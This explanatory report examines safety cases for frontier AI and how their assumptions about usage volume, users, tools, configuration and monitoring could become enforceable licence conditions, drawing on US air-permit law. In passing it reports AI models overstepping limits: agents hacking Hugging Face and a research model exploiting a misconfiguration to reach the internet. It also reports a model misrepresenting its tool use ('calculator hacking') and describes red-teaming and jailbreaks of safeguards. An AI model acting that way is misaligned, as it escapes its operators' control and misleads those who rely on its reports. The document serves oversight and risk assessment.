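# Licence conditions that keep AI deployment within the assumptions of its safety case

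## What is a safety case, and what does it take for granted?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written them for decades, usually to support a large decision such as whether to build, buy or license something. Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The argument holds only under certain conditions, such as a certain number of users, a particular set of tools and a specific filter being switched on.

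A licence (or permit) is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and it can carry conditions. A regulator could in principle use these conditions to permit an AI system to run only while the assumptions behind its safety case still hold. There is little experience of doing this with frontier AI. Most of the experience comes from air and water permits, nuclear plants, medical devices and driverless cars, and only part of it applies to AI.

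### The parts of a safety case

The definition above follows one in Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard, which includes the phrase "a given application in a given environment". In 2024, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies frontier models, adopted that wording for AI in its research programme *Safety cases at AISI*. A safety case needs a claim that defines "safe", evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope within which the argument is valid, and includes the assumptions in that scope. An assumption is something about use, users, tools, settings or safeguards that the writer takes as true and on which the conclusion depends.

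Buhl and colleagues require the claim in a safety case to concern an outcome, so stating that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not enough. Their sample claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reader should presume the system unsafe until convinced by the argument.

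A hypothetical example shows how these parts work together. A developer wants to offer businesses a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. The safety case concerns the risk that the agent tries to break into someone else's computer.

- The claim is that, across all customers, the developer expects fewer than one such attempt a year to get past its safeguards.
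- The evidence comes from tests. About one run in a million included an attempt, and a safeguard classifier (a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks dangerous ones) stopped 99 percent of the attempts.
- The argument is a multiplication. At 100,000 runs a day there are 36.5 million runs a year, hence 36.5 attempts, of which 1 percent, or about 0.37, get through.

The claim holds because 0.37 is less than one. Its assumptions are everything the multiplication depends on that the tests did not establish. The most obvious is the figure of 100,000 runs a day. If everything else stayed the same, the claim would fail at about 274,000 runs a day.

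### Five kinds of assumption

For licensing, it helps to sort assumptions by what an inspector would have to examine. The coding agent's safety case depends on five kinds.

The simplest assumption in a safety case is how much the AI will be used. The usage rate, or amount of use in a stated time, can be measured in queries, agent runs, users or copies running at once. The safety case in the example relies on a forecast of 100,000 runs a day.

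Who the users are matters because the 99 percent figure came from tests with the sort of requests that ordinary employees make. The figure is weak evidence about a criminal with a stolen login, who will write requests designed to get past the classifier. Developers are poorly placed to list such people in advance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios.

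Tool access is a model's ability to act on things such as the internet, files or accounts, rather than only produce text. Suppose the developer tested the agent on a copy of the customer's code with no internet connection. If the customer then connects the agent to the company's cloud account, the agent has new ways to do harm, and the rate of one attempt in a million came from tests without that access.

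The running system's configuration covers the model version, its instructions, the surrounding software, the computing budget and the safeguards. An upgrade might give the agent a day per task when the tests allowed only an hour. Buhl and colleagues allow for such drift in their sample case with one margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and another for further training, with a threshold at 10 percent of the original training compute. The developer must prepare a new safety case if changes go beyond those margins.

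Monitoring and response back up the safeguards. The classifier stops 99 percent of single attempts, but a blocked agent can try again unless someone ends the run. If it gets ten tries, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10 percent. The yearly figure then rises from 0.37 to about 3.5. So the example assumes a prompt response to alerts, which requires staff on duty and a working alarm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims, in its own research, to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could still act for an hour even if both targets were met.

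How much each kind of assumption matters depends on the argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories, one of which is total inability, meaning that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For an inability argument, the number of users hardly matters, but tools and configuration matter a great deal because both can add ability. Once a developer argues from safeguards, all five kinds matter. Some developers have reached that point. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability in the company's own policy, and inability is no longer a plausible argument about cyber attacks for a model like that.

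### Why an assumption binds nobody

Suppose the coding agent sells well and customers run it 500,000 times a day. The safety case no longer supports its claim, but nobody has broken a rule, because writing "we expect 100,000 runs a day" creates no duty to stay below that number. The same is true of the "must" in the sample case by Buhl and colleagues. A developer that exceeds the margins without preparing a new safety case has broken only a commitment it made to itself.

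A duty must come from a source outside the document, such as a statute, a regulator's licence, a regulator's order to a particular firm, or a contract between two parties. A deployment condition is a binding requirement on how, where, by whom or how much a system may be used. A licence condition is a deployment condition, or some other duty, attached to official permission. Several other documents contain similar sentences but have quite different force.

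| Document | Who writes and changes it | What follows a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | A regulator, under powers from a statute | A breach of law, with penalties or loss of the licence |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing, unless a law, licence or contract refers to it |
| Instructions for use | The developer | Depends on whether a law obliges the user to follow them |
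| Terms of service | The developer, as a contract with its customers | The developer may close the account or sue, or let the matter pass |
| Published safety policy | The company itself | Criticism, unless a law gives the policy force |

Terms of service look the most like licence conditions because they are binding, but they bind the customer to the developer, and no regulator is party to the contract. A developer has good reason to act against a customer who resells access to criminals, but much less reason to enforce a ceiling on total use, because it earns money from every run above the ceiling.

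A company's safety policy has the opposite weakness, because it covers the company's own conduct and the company can revise it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that developers may update these policies as their understanding of the risks grows. Such updates are sensible, but they make a policy awkward to use as a limit on the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

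The law can require some of a company's safety practices while others remain company policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of its approach to emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond those requirements. A strongly worded safeguard may therefore be voluntary, and readers have to check which law, if any, covers it.

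More standards may appear soon. The commentator thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play. Until those points are settled, the proposal belongs in the lower rows of the table. Deployment licences would go further, but they too have only been proposed.

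### How safety cases reached frontier AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Elsewhere, firms in sectors such as energy and transport assured safety mainly by following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach. A firm could obey every rule without asking what else might go wrong, whereas a safety case required it to ask. It is less clear whether safety cases also prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective, and critics have long warned that they can give false assurance.

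Work on safety cases for AI began in earnest in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published their framework that March. The AI Security Institute then started a programme limited to "sketches", because a full case for much more advanced models would have depended on the results of experiments nobody had run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own sketches and said that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues conceded in a later Institute post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that nobody could yet write a full and correct one. They did not know, for example, how to word the top claim or how to put a number on confidence in an argument. A regulator who wants to turn assumptions into conditions should take this seriously, because keeping a system within the assumptions of a safety case does not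 show that the system is safe if the argument is bad.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the AI literature more sharply, from within safety engineering, for borrowing the name of the safety case and leaving out much of the method. In established industries, the case develops with the system, from the first design work until the operator takes it out of service. Writers on frontier AI mostly treat it as a justification at the time of release. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with a birdstrike test as one step among many. AI developers, it argues, claim a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. The danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document exists to approve a decision already made.

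The criticism is fair for much of the early work, though somewhat harsh. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could extend to decisions about training, and the 2024 sample case, with its margins, does cover the period after release. For licensing, the neglected years after release matter most, since that is when customers begin to test the assumptions. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change as knowledge does. The objection applies to licence conditions too, since they are also fixed. The best reply is probably that a licence should fix only the assumption, so that the argument behind it can still be revised. A developer with new evidence that 300,000 runs a day are safe can revise its case and apply for a higher limit, though it will have to wait for an answer.

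In 2026, OpenAI focused on training instead. In July, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 September, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

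The guidelines have some force inside OpenAI. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague from another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the safety case, a plan for pausing all related runs takes effect. This last rule ties permission to the safety case's assumptions much as a licence would, except that OpenAI grants the permission to itself.

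The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out what a deployment licence concerns, both external deployment and internal use (the use of a model inside the company that built it). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, says that the company has since added safety cases to its own procedures, which also require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to the public.

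### Where practice can slip away from the case

Even a binding condition may fail to keep a system within the assumptions of its safety case. This can happen in three ways, all of which the coding agent illustrates.

One gap arises when a permit counts runs over a longer period than the safety case assessed. Suppose the developer assessed 100,000 runs a day and the permit allows 36.5 million a year. The totals are the same, but the developer could run 3 million a day and use up the allowance in about twelve days. The expected number of attempts that get past the classifier on a first try would still be 0.37 for the year, but staff hired to respond to alerts from 100,000 runs a day could not keep up with thirty times as many.

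Another gap lies between what is measured and what matters. Runs are easy to count, but a daily cap on their number treats a week-long run the same as a five-minute one. OpenAI had a version of this problem in July 2026, when internal use of a new long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. It paused that use and concluded that an evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real deployment. Safety performance indicators are one attempt to close this gap. They track whether the claims in a safety case still hold once a system is in service.

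Finally, the running system may differ from the permitted one. A developer may update the model, a customer may connect a new tool, or a setting may be wrong. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* describes an internal research model that exploited a misconfiguration in September 2026 and briefly gained limited internet access. No licence was involved, but a permit for a system with no internet access would have described the intended system and not the one that was running.

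## How much do the amount of use, the tools and the settings change the risk?

The expected number of serious failures in a year is the number of runs, N, multiplied by the probability, p, that a run ends in one. A usage limit restricts N, while the tools, settings, safeguards and users mainly affect p. Both numbers can change a great deal even if the model stays the same.

### How failures add up

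If runs fail independently, each with probability p, then N runs produce Np failures on average. The chance that none fails is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1−(1−p)^N. Suppose p is 1 in 10 million. A million runs a year then give 0.1 expected failures and about a 10 percent chance of at least one. Ten million runs give one expected failure and a 63 percent chance of at least one. At 100 million runs, the expected number is ten, and a year without any failures is extremely unlikely.

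The expected number of attempts that get past the safeguards is easy to confuse with the chance that at least one does. The coding agent's safety case put the expected number at 0.37 a year, which means the chance is about 31 percent. At about 274,000 runs a day, where the claim fails, the chance is 63 percent.

Even when the failure rate per action is low, a failure becomes likely over enough actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when software agents may act without human approval, includes an example in which tests have shown that the failure rate is at most 5 in 1,000 actions. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions is 99.3 percent.

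### A usage limit from clean tests

The same arithmetic can turn test results into a usage limit. Suppose testers run the system n times and see no serious failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often pass. The usual approach is to find the failure rate p at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no serious failures, by solving (1−p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the answer is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

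If n test runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the probability of failure per run is 3/n. If a regulator tolerates R expected failures over the licence period, the developer may therefore sell at most Rn/3 runs. For example, 30,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, so if R is 0.1, the developer may sell about 1,000 runs.

| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate they leave open | Runs allowed if R = 0.1 |
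|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 17 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 33,000 |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 36.5 million |

The bottom row is the coding agent's forecast for a year. The limit rises only in proportion to testing, so at R = 0.1 a developer must always run thirty tests for each run it may sell. It could count live runs without failures as further tests, provided it would notice a failure, but a thousand live runs a year add only a thirtieth to the original 30,000 tests. At that growth rate, the limit would take about 21 years to double.

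The limit is deliberately cautious, since the true failure rate may be far below the bound. Safety cases mostly reduce the testing needed by splitting the risk into steps. In the coding agent's case, an attempt gets past the safeguards in one run in 100 million, and bounding that rate directly would take about 300 million runs without a failure. Testing the agent and the classifier separately takes far fewer, because ten million runs would show about ten attempts, and a few thousand staged attempts would give a fair estimate of the classifier's 99 percent catch rate. This approach also assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones.

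### Why clean tests rarely support mass use

The first row of the table matches a real test suite, AdvBench, which has 520 prompts and is one of the most widely cited public sets of harmful prompts. Kaur examined eight such suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5 percent, and seven of the eight suites are that large. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same standard requires about 30,000 prompts. The suites are therefore useful for detecting common harms, but safety cases for frontier models are mostly about rare ones.

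Even 30,000 prompts may be worth much less than they appear. Test writers produce prompts in families, with many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1+(m−1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 prompts then count as roughly 8,800, and the limit drops from 1,000 runs to about 290. (The correction is approximate.)

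Clean tests don't show how a system handles inputs unlike the ones tested. If a failure occurs only on requests that the testers never made, the system could pass any number of tests and still fail constantly in real use. Nor do clean tests show how the system behaves under different conditions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the case of an agent that is allowed to act independently after a run of clean results under human approval. Those results bound the failure rate with a person checking, but the operator needs to know the rate without one.

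One remedy is to test on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an existing OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had the next model write it. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's rate after release. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted rate was generally within a factor of two to five of the actual one. That is good enough to rank risks, though only 11 of the 20 category forecasts for GPT-5.4 beat the simple guess that nothing would change. The volume problem also remains. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is about 10 percent.

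The formula does not hold when runs fail together. Suppose that p is again 1 in 10 million and customers make 10 million runs a year. If failures are independent, about one occurs each year. Suppose instead that all failures come from a shared flaw, such as a bad update, which strikes one year in a hundred and ruins 100 runs. The long-run average is the same, but all 100 failures fall in one year. This is a realistic worry because copies of one model share nearly everything. Clean tests are little help against such a flaw, because 30,000 runs in one week amount to a single observation of it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a more refined rule that lets testers stop once they have bounded the chance of a failure nobody has yet seen, but the basic version of the rule also assumes independent inputs drawn from one unchanging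 source.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

A clean test shows only that a query did not produce a dangerous answer on that occasion. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets 99 refusals may get a harmful answer on the hundredth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by estimating the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

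Jones and colleagues then asked how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. A set of 1,000 queries shows the worst 1 percent and the worst 0.1 percent, and the method extends the trend to the worst query in 100,000. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the score of the worst query in n should rise in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

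Jones and colleagues ran their main experiments on Anthropic models from 2024, using machine-written queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all sample sizes and models, they came that close in 72 percent of cases. About a third of their forecasts underestimated the risk, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query works often, because many small chances add up.

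For a regulator, this forecasting method is more useful than the rule of three because it can estimate risk at volumes far beyond the test. The estimates are still rough. More than a quarter of the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten, which could be the difference between an acceptable service and an unacceptable one. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would keep asking the same sorts of questions and that attackers would not adapt. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk, which would make the forecast less dependent on the first assumption.

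Later methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate rates of harmful output of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method samples answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, where harmful output is common, and corrects for the difference between those versions and the original. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models, two of them frontier models, consume extreme amounts of computing resources. These estimates also hold only for a reference set of prompts.

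### When users mean harm

The volume formula works for accidents, where every run carries a similar small risk, but it works poorly for deliberate misuse, because one criminal may send thousands of requests in pursuit of a single crime while a million other users send no such requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore counts attempts. In its example, an attempt is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

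Their "uplift model" estimates how much an AI assistant adds to the harm that such people would cause anyway. Yearly risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage from each success and the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long a person keeps trying. An assistant without safeguards shortens the work, and safeguards reduce the time saved.

To measure how much time safeguards add, a red team (people paid to get past them) works through a representative set of harmful requests and records the hours spent. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team studies. A person who makes Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. They therefore need longer to reach the same chance of success, and some people will give up first.

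As an invented example, suppose there are 50 attempted attacks a year, of which 1 in 1,000 would succeed with no assistant and 3 in 1,000 with the safeguarded one. The assistant then adds 0.1 successful attacks a year. If somebody finds an easy way past the safeguards and the success rate rises to 20 in 1,000, the assistant adds 0.95 a year, even though the developer has sold no extra runs.

A limit on total runs would do little about this. Identity checks, account bans and fast repairs would do more, because they make evasion take longer. The number of users also matters, though less directly, because more users will find and share more weaknesses. The model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, which seems doubtful if wide release of a capable assistant encourages people who would otherwise not have tried.

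The safety case also relies heavily on an assumption about response time. Clymer and colleagues simulated the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because misuse attempts take a long time. The hypothetical developer commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, which leaves two months to spare, but the safety case would fail if this took four months.

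Neither figure should go straight into a licence. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and the one-month period arbitrary. They also assume that attempts are independent and evenly spread over the year, and that news of a jailbreak does not lead to more attempts. A rush of attempts after a jailbreak is published would shorten the three months. They leave open the problem of harms that take days and need only a few requests, for which a one-month deadline would be useless.

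### Computing budget and surrounding software

Customers can make a model more capable by letting it work for longer. The amount of work is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that also tests models on hacking tasks, gave agents far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so price will not stop many customers.

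In AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability*, the best models given 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI also built a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) appears to date the briefing to 3 July.

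This matters most for a safety case that argues from inability. A developer that tested with 10 million tokens could have accurately reported that its model failed the 20-hour attack, and a customer could have made that result out of date just by raising the token limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers models released up to February 2026 and finds gains of up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off and no technical sophistication required of the operator. A cap on the number of runs would not prevent this, because it does not limit the tokens used in each run.

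Extra computing does not improve performance on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The results also measure ability, so they show how much damage an agent could do if someone misused it or it went wrong, but not whether either becomes more frequent.

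The software around the model can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with software that preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

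That pair slightly overstates the effect of the software, because the two runs also used different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results. At the maximum reasoning setting, changing the software raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent and reduced the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. An inspector who judged capability only by spending would therefore have ranked the two systems in the wrong order.

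The effect of the reasoning setting also depends on the software. With the standard software, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the reasoning setting, while with the other software they stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. A developer that varied one setting at a time from the standard set-up would have learnt little about the best combination. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

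Scores therefore mean little without the configuration that produced them, which people easily lose track of. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard software. Those scores were for harmless puzzle games, but a regulator could make the same mistake with a hacking test.

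Misbehaviour rates also change with the configuration, though the evidence is less clear. In OpenAI's ChatGPT data, the typical variation within the life of one model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that updates to the model's standing instructions and other adjustments during that time complicate the comparison. Those adjustments matter for a licence because a permit naming only the model would allow them.

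### Tools

There is less evidence on tools. A regulator would want to see one model attempt the same dangerous tasks with and without a given tool, but the available results only approximate that comparison. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up where it could write and execute code, and the model built its own maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for each game. ARC Prize gives no score for that set-up and says that results from it reflect the model and its tools together.

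OpenAI's simulation study shows more clearly how a tool can affect risk. Some of the company's models developed a habit that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. A model without a browser cannot do this, so the tool made the failure possible. The simulation also predicted this failure less accurately than any other. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a regulator had been willing to tolerate 17 cases and had used the forecast to set a limit of a million conversations, there would have been about 352. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live one.

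Such differences are hard to remove when an agent acts on the outside world. A coding session may involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files and services that have since changed. Testers cannot simply connect an unreleased model to live systems, because the test might cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. That figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what random guessing would give, once the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

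This shows that realistic testing with tools is possible, at least for a company with such records, but it does not extend to tools that nobody has used yet. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their forecasts after a step-change in what a model can act on. A customer who connects the coding agent to a cloud account makes that sort of change. A regulator can recalculate a usage limit when new evidence arrives, but it has no formula for the effect of a new tool, so somebody has to test the system with the tool connected.

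## How does an assumption become a condition that can be enforced?

A regulator that knows a safety case's assumptions must still write them as conditions it can enforce. For the coding agent, these assumptions include 100,000 runs a day, no internet connection and a classifier that stops 99 percent of attempts. A condition has practical enforceability if an inspector can use existing records to check it and prove a breach. The idea comes from American air permits, the best-documented model for this kind of drafting. In the 1980s a court had to decide which limits in a factory's permit should count, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then wrote rules on how to draft them.

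### A plant's potential to emit

In parts of the United States where the air is relatively clean, a company needs a special permit before it builds a "major" source of air pollution. For the factories in the court case, a plant was "major" if it emitted, or had the potential to emit, at least 250 tons a year of any pollutant. The permit requires the best available pollution controls and can take two years to get, so companies have a strong reason to stay below that threshold.

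A plant's potential to emit is the most it could release under its physical and operational design. *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* (Hunt and Seitz, 1989) explained to EPA's regional offices that this is the emission rate at full capacity multiplied by the share of capacity in use and the hours of operation. If the permit limits neither capacity nor hours, the calculation assumes full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year.

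Suppose a plant emits 70 pounds of carbon monoxide an hour at full capacity. Its potential emissions are about 307 tons a year, which makes it a major source. A binding limit of 7,000 operating hours a year lowers this to 245 tons, and the company avoids the longer process. Even if the company had always planned to run the plant for only 7,000 hours, the plan alone would not have counted. EPA uses the term "synthetic minor source" for a plant that stays below the major-source threshold only because of limits in its permit.

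### The Louisiana-Pacific case

In 1983 the timber company Louisiana-Pacific began building two plants in Colorado, at Kremmling and Olathe, to make waferboard, a plywood substitute pressed from wood chips. State officials estimated that the Kremmling plant would emit 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds (carbon-based vapours, in this case largely from heated wood) each year. According to the judge in *US v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp* (Arraj, 1987), they then turned these estimates into conditions by copying the two numbers into the permits as yearly caps.

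EPA sued in 1986 because the company had built both plants without the special permit. Louisiana-Pacific replied that the caps kept each plant's potential emissions well below 250 tons. In October 1987 the judge refused to count the caps. He reasoned that limits on hours or materials are fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can check them against the testimony of company officers, internal letters, and accounting, purchasing and production records, but that compliance with a blanket limit on emissions would be "virtually impossible to verify or enforce". A factory keeps purchase records anyway, but it has no record of what left the chimney unless someone installed an instrument there.

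The ruling only stopped emission caps from reducing a plant's potential emissions on paper, and didn't forbid the caps themselves. It was also an alternative ground for the decision. Adams (1987), in *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation, D. Colo., Interpreting Certain PSD Regulations*, told colleagues at EPA that the judge had already found that the permits could not help the company, since the state issued them months after construction began. The ruling came from a trial court, and its wider influence comes from EPA's decision to base national guidance on it.

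The case went to trial in January 1988, and the evidence supported the judge's point about records. The judgment, circulated by Alushin (1988) as *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation*, describes long disputes over what the plants emitted. During one test at Olathe, the testers put so much wet bark into a heater that the fire smouldered and at one point went out. Carbon monoxide emissions were three times those at Kremmling. EPA's engineer used the result to calculate potential emissions of 437.9 tons a year, while the company's consultant calculated 196 using a different test and the permit's cap on production. The judge rejected the smouldering test because potential emissions are the maximum when a plant runs as designed, and the government lost its claim about Olathe. At Kremmling, potential emissions of volatile organic compounds were either 265 or 293.5 tons, depending on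 the method of analysis.

Production was much easier to establish. The permits capped each plant at 49,950 tons of waferboard a year, or about 90 million square feet. Kremmling made 106 million square feet in 1986, and the judge could date the breach to around November. Assuming the cap held, the consultant had put Kremmling's potential emissions at 193.7 or 216 tons, depending on the method, both below the threshold for a major source. But the company had knowingly exceeded the cap, so the judge would not count it, and without it the plant was a major source under either method. He imposed a penalty of $65,000.

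The judgment also records some drafting problems that would be easy to repeat in AI licences. Louisiana-Pacific had told EPA that the permits limited the plants to 8,000 hours a year, and EPA's engineer recalculated on that basis. None of the 19 permits contained that limit. Four mentioned 8,000 hours, but only to explain that other limits were "based on" that figure. Similarly, a safety case's forecast of 100,000 runs a day does not limit the number of runs.

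The permits for two saws at Kremmling also used the wrong unit, capping production at 49,950 sheets of board instead of 49,950 tons. A ton is roughly 56 sheets, so a literal reading would have cut the permitted output by 98 percent. Neither side raised the point, and the judge, who admitted to some confusion, did not address it.

The government also objected that the production cap covered only finished board, so the company could make more than 49,950 tons and trim off the excess. The judge accepted the cap anyway because the consultant had calculated emissions per ton of finished board, a figure that already included the emissions from making the trimmings. A cap works if it counts the same thing as the evidence behind it. If a developer measures failures per run started, a cap on runs completed would leave out runs that crashed or were cancelled by users, some of which may be failures.

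### EPA's rules for drafting limits

Under the guidance that Hunt and Seitz issued on 13 June 1989, a limit can reduce a plant's potential to emit only if the limit has legal force, normally through a permit from an approved programme, and can be enforced in practice. They treat practical enforceability as part of legal force, since a limit that nobody can enforce has no real legal force.

Their main rule is that a permit must limit operation as well as outcome. Besides a cap on emissions, it needs a cap on production, materials, fuel or hours, or a requirement to run pollution controls. In one of their examples, a waferboard plant could emit more than 300 tons of carbon monoxide a year, and its permit fails because it contains only a limit of 249 tons. The officials should have worked out how many hours or how much production would result in 249 tons and included that limit too. A rock-crushing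 plant needs no operating limit because it could not emit more than 240 tons even at full capacity without controls.

Each condition must also be enforceable on its own. A permit that restricts both the type and the amount of fuel should do so in two separate conditions, so that officials can still enforce one if the other is hard to monitor. A single condition allowing "250,000 gallons of low-sulphur fuel" could also lead to a dispute over whether high-sulphur fuel counts towards the 250,000.

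The third rule is to require records. A permit that limits hours or output should make the company keep an operating log and let inspectors see it. Hunt and Seitz also want limits to cover short periods, generally no more than a month, so that officials don't have to wait a year to prove a breach.

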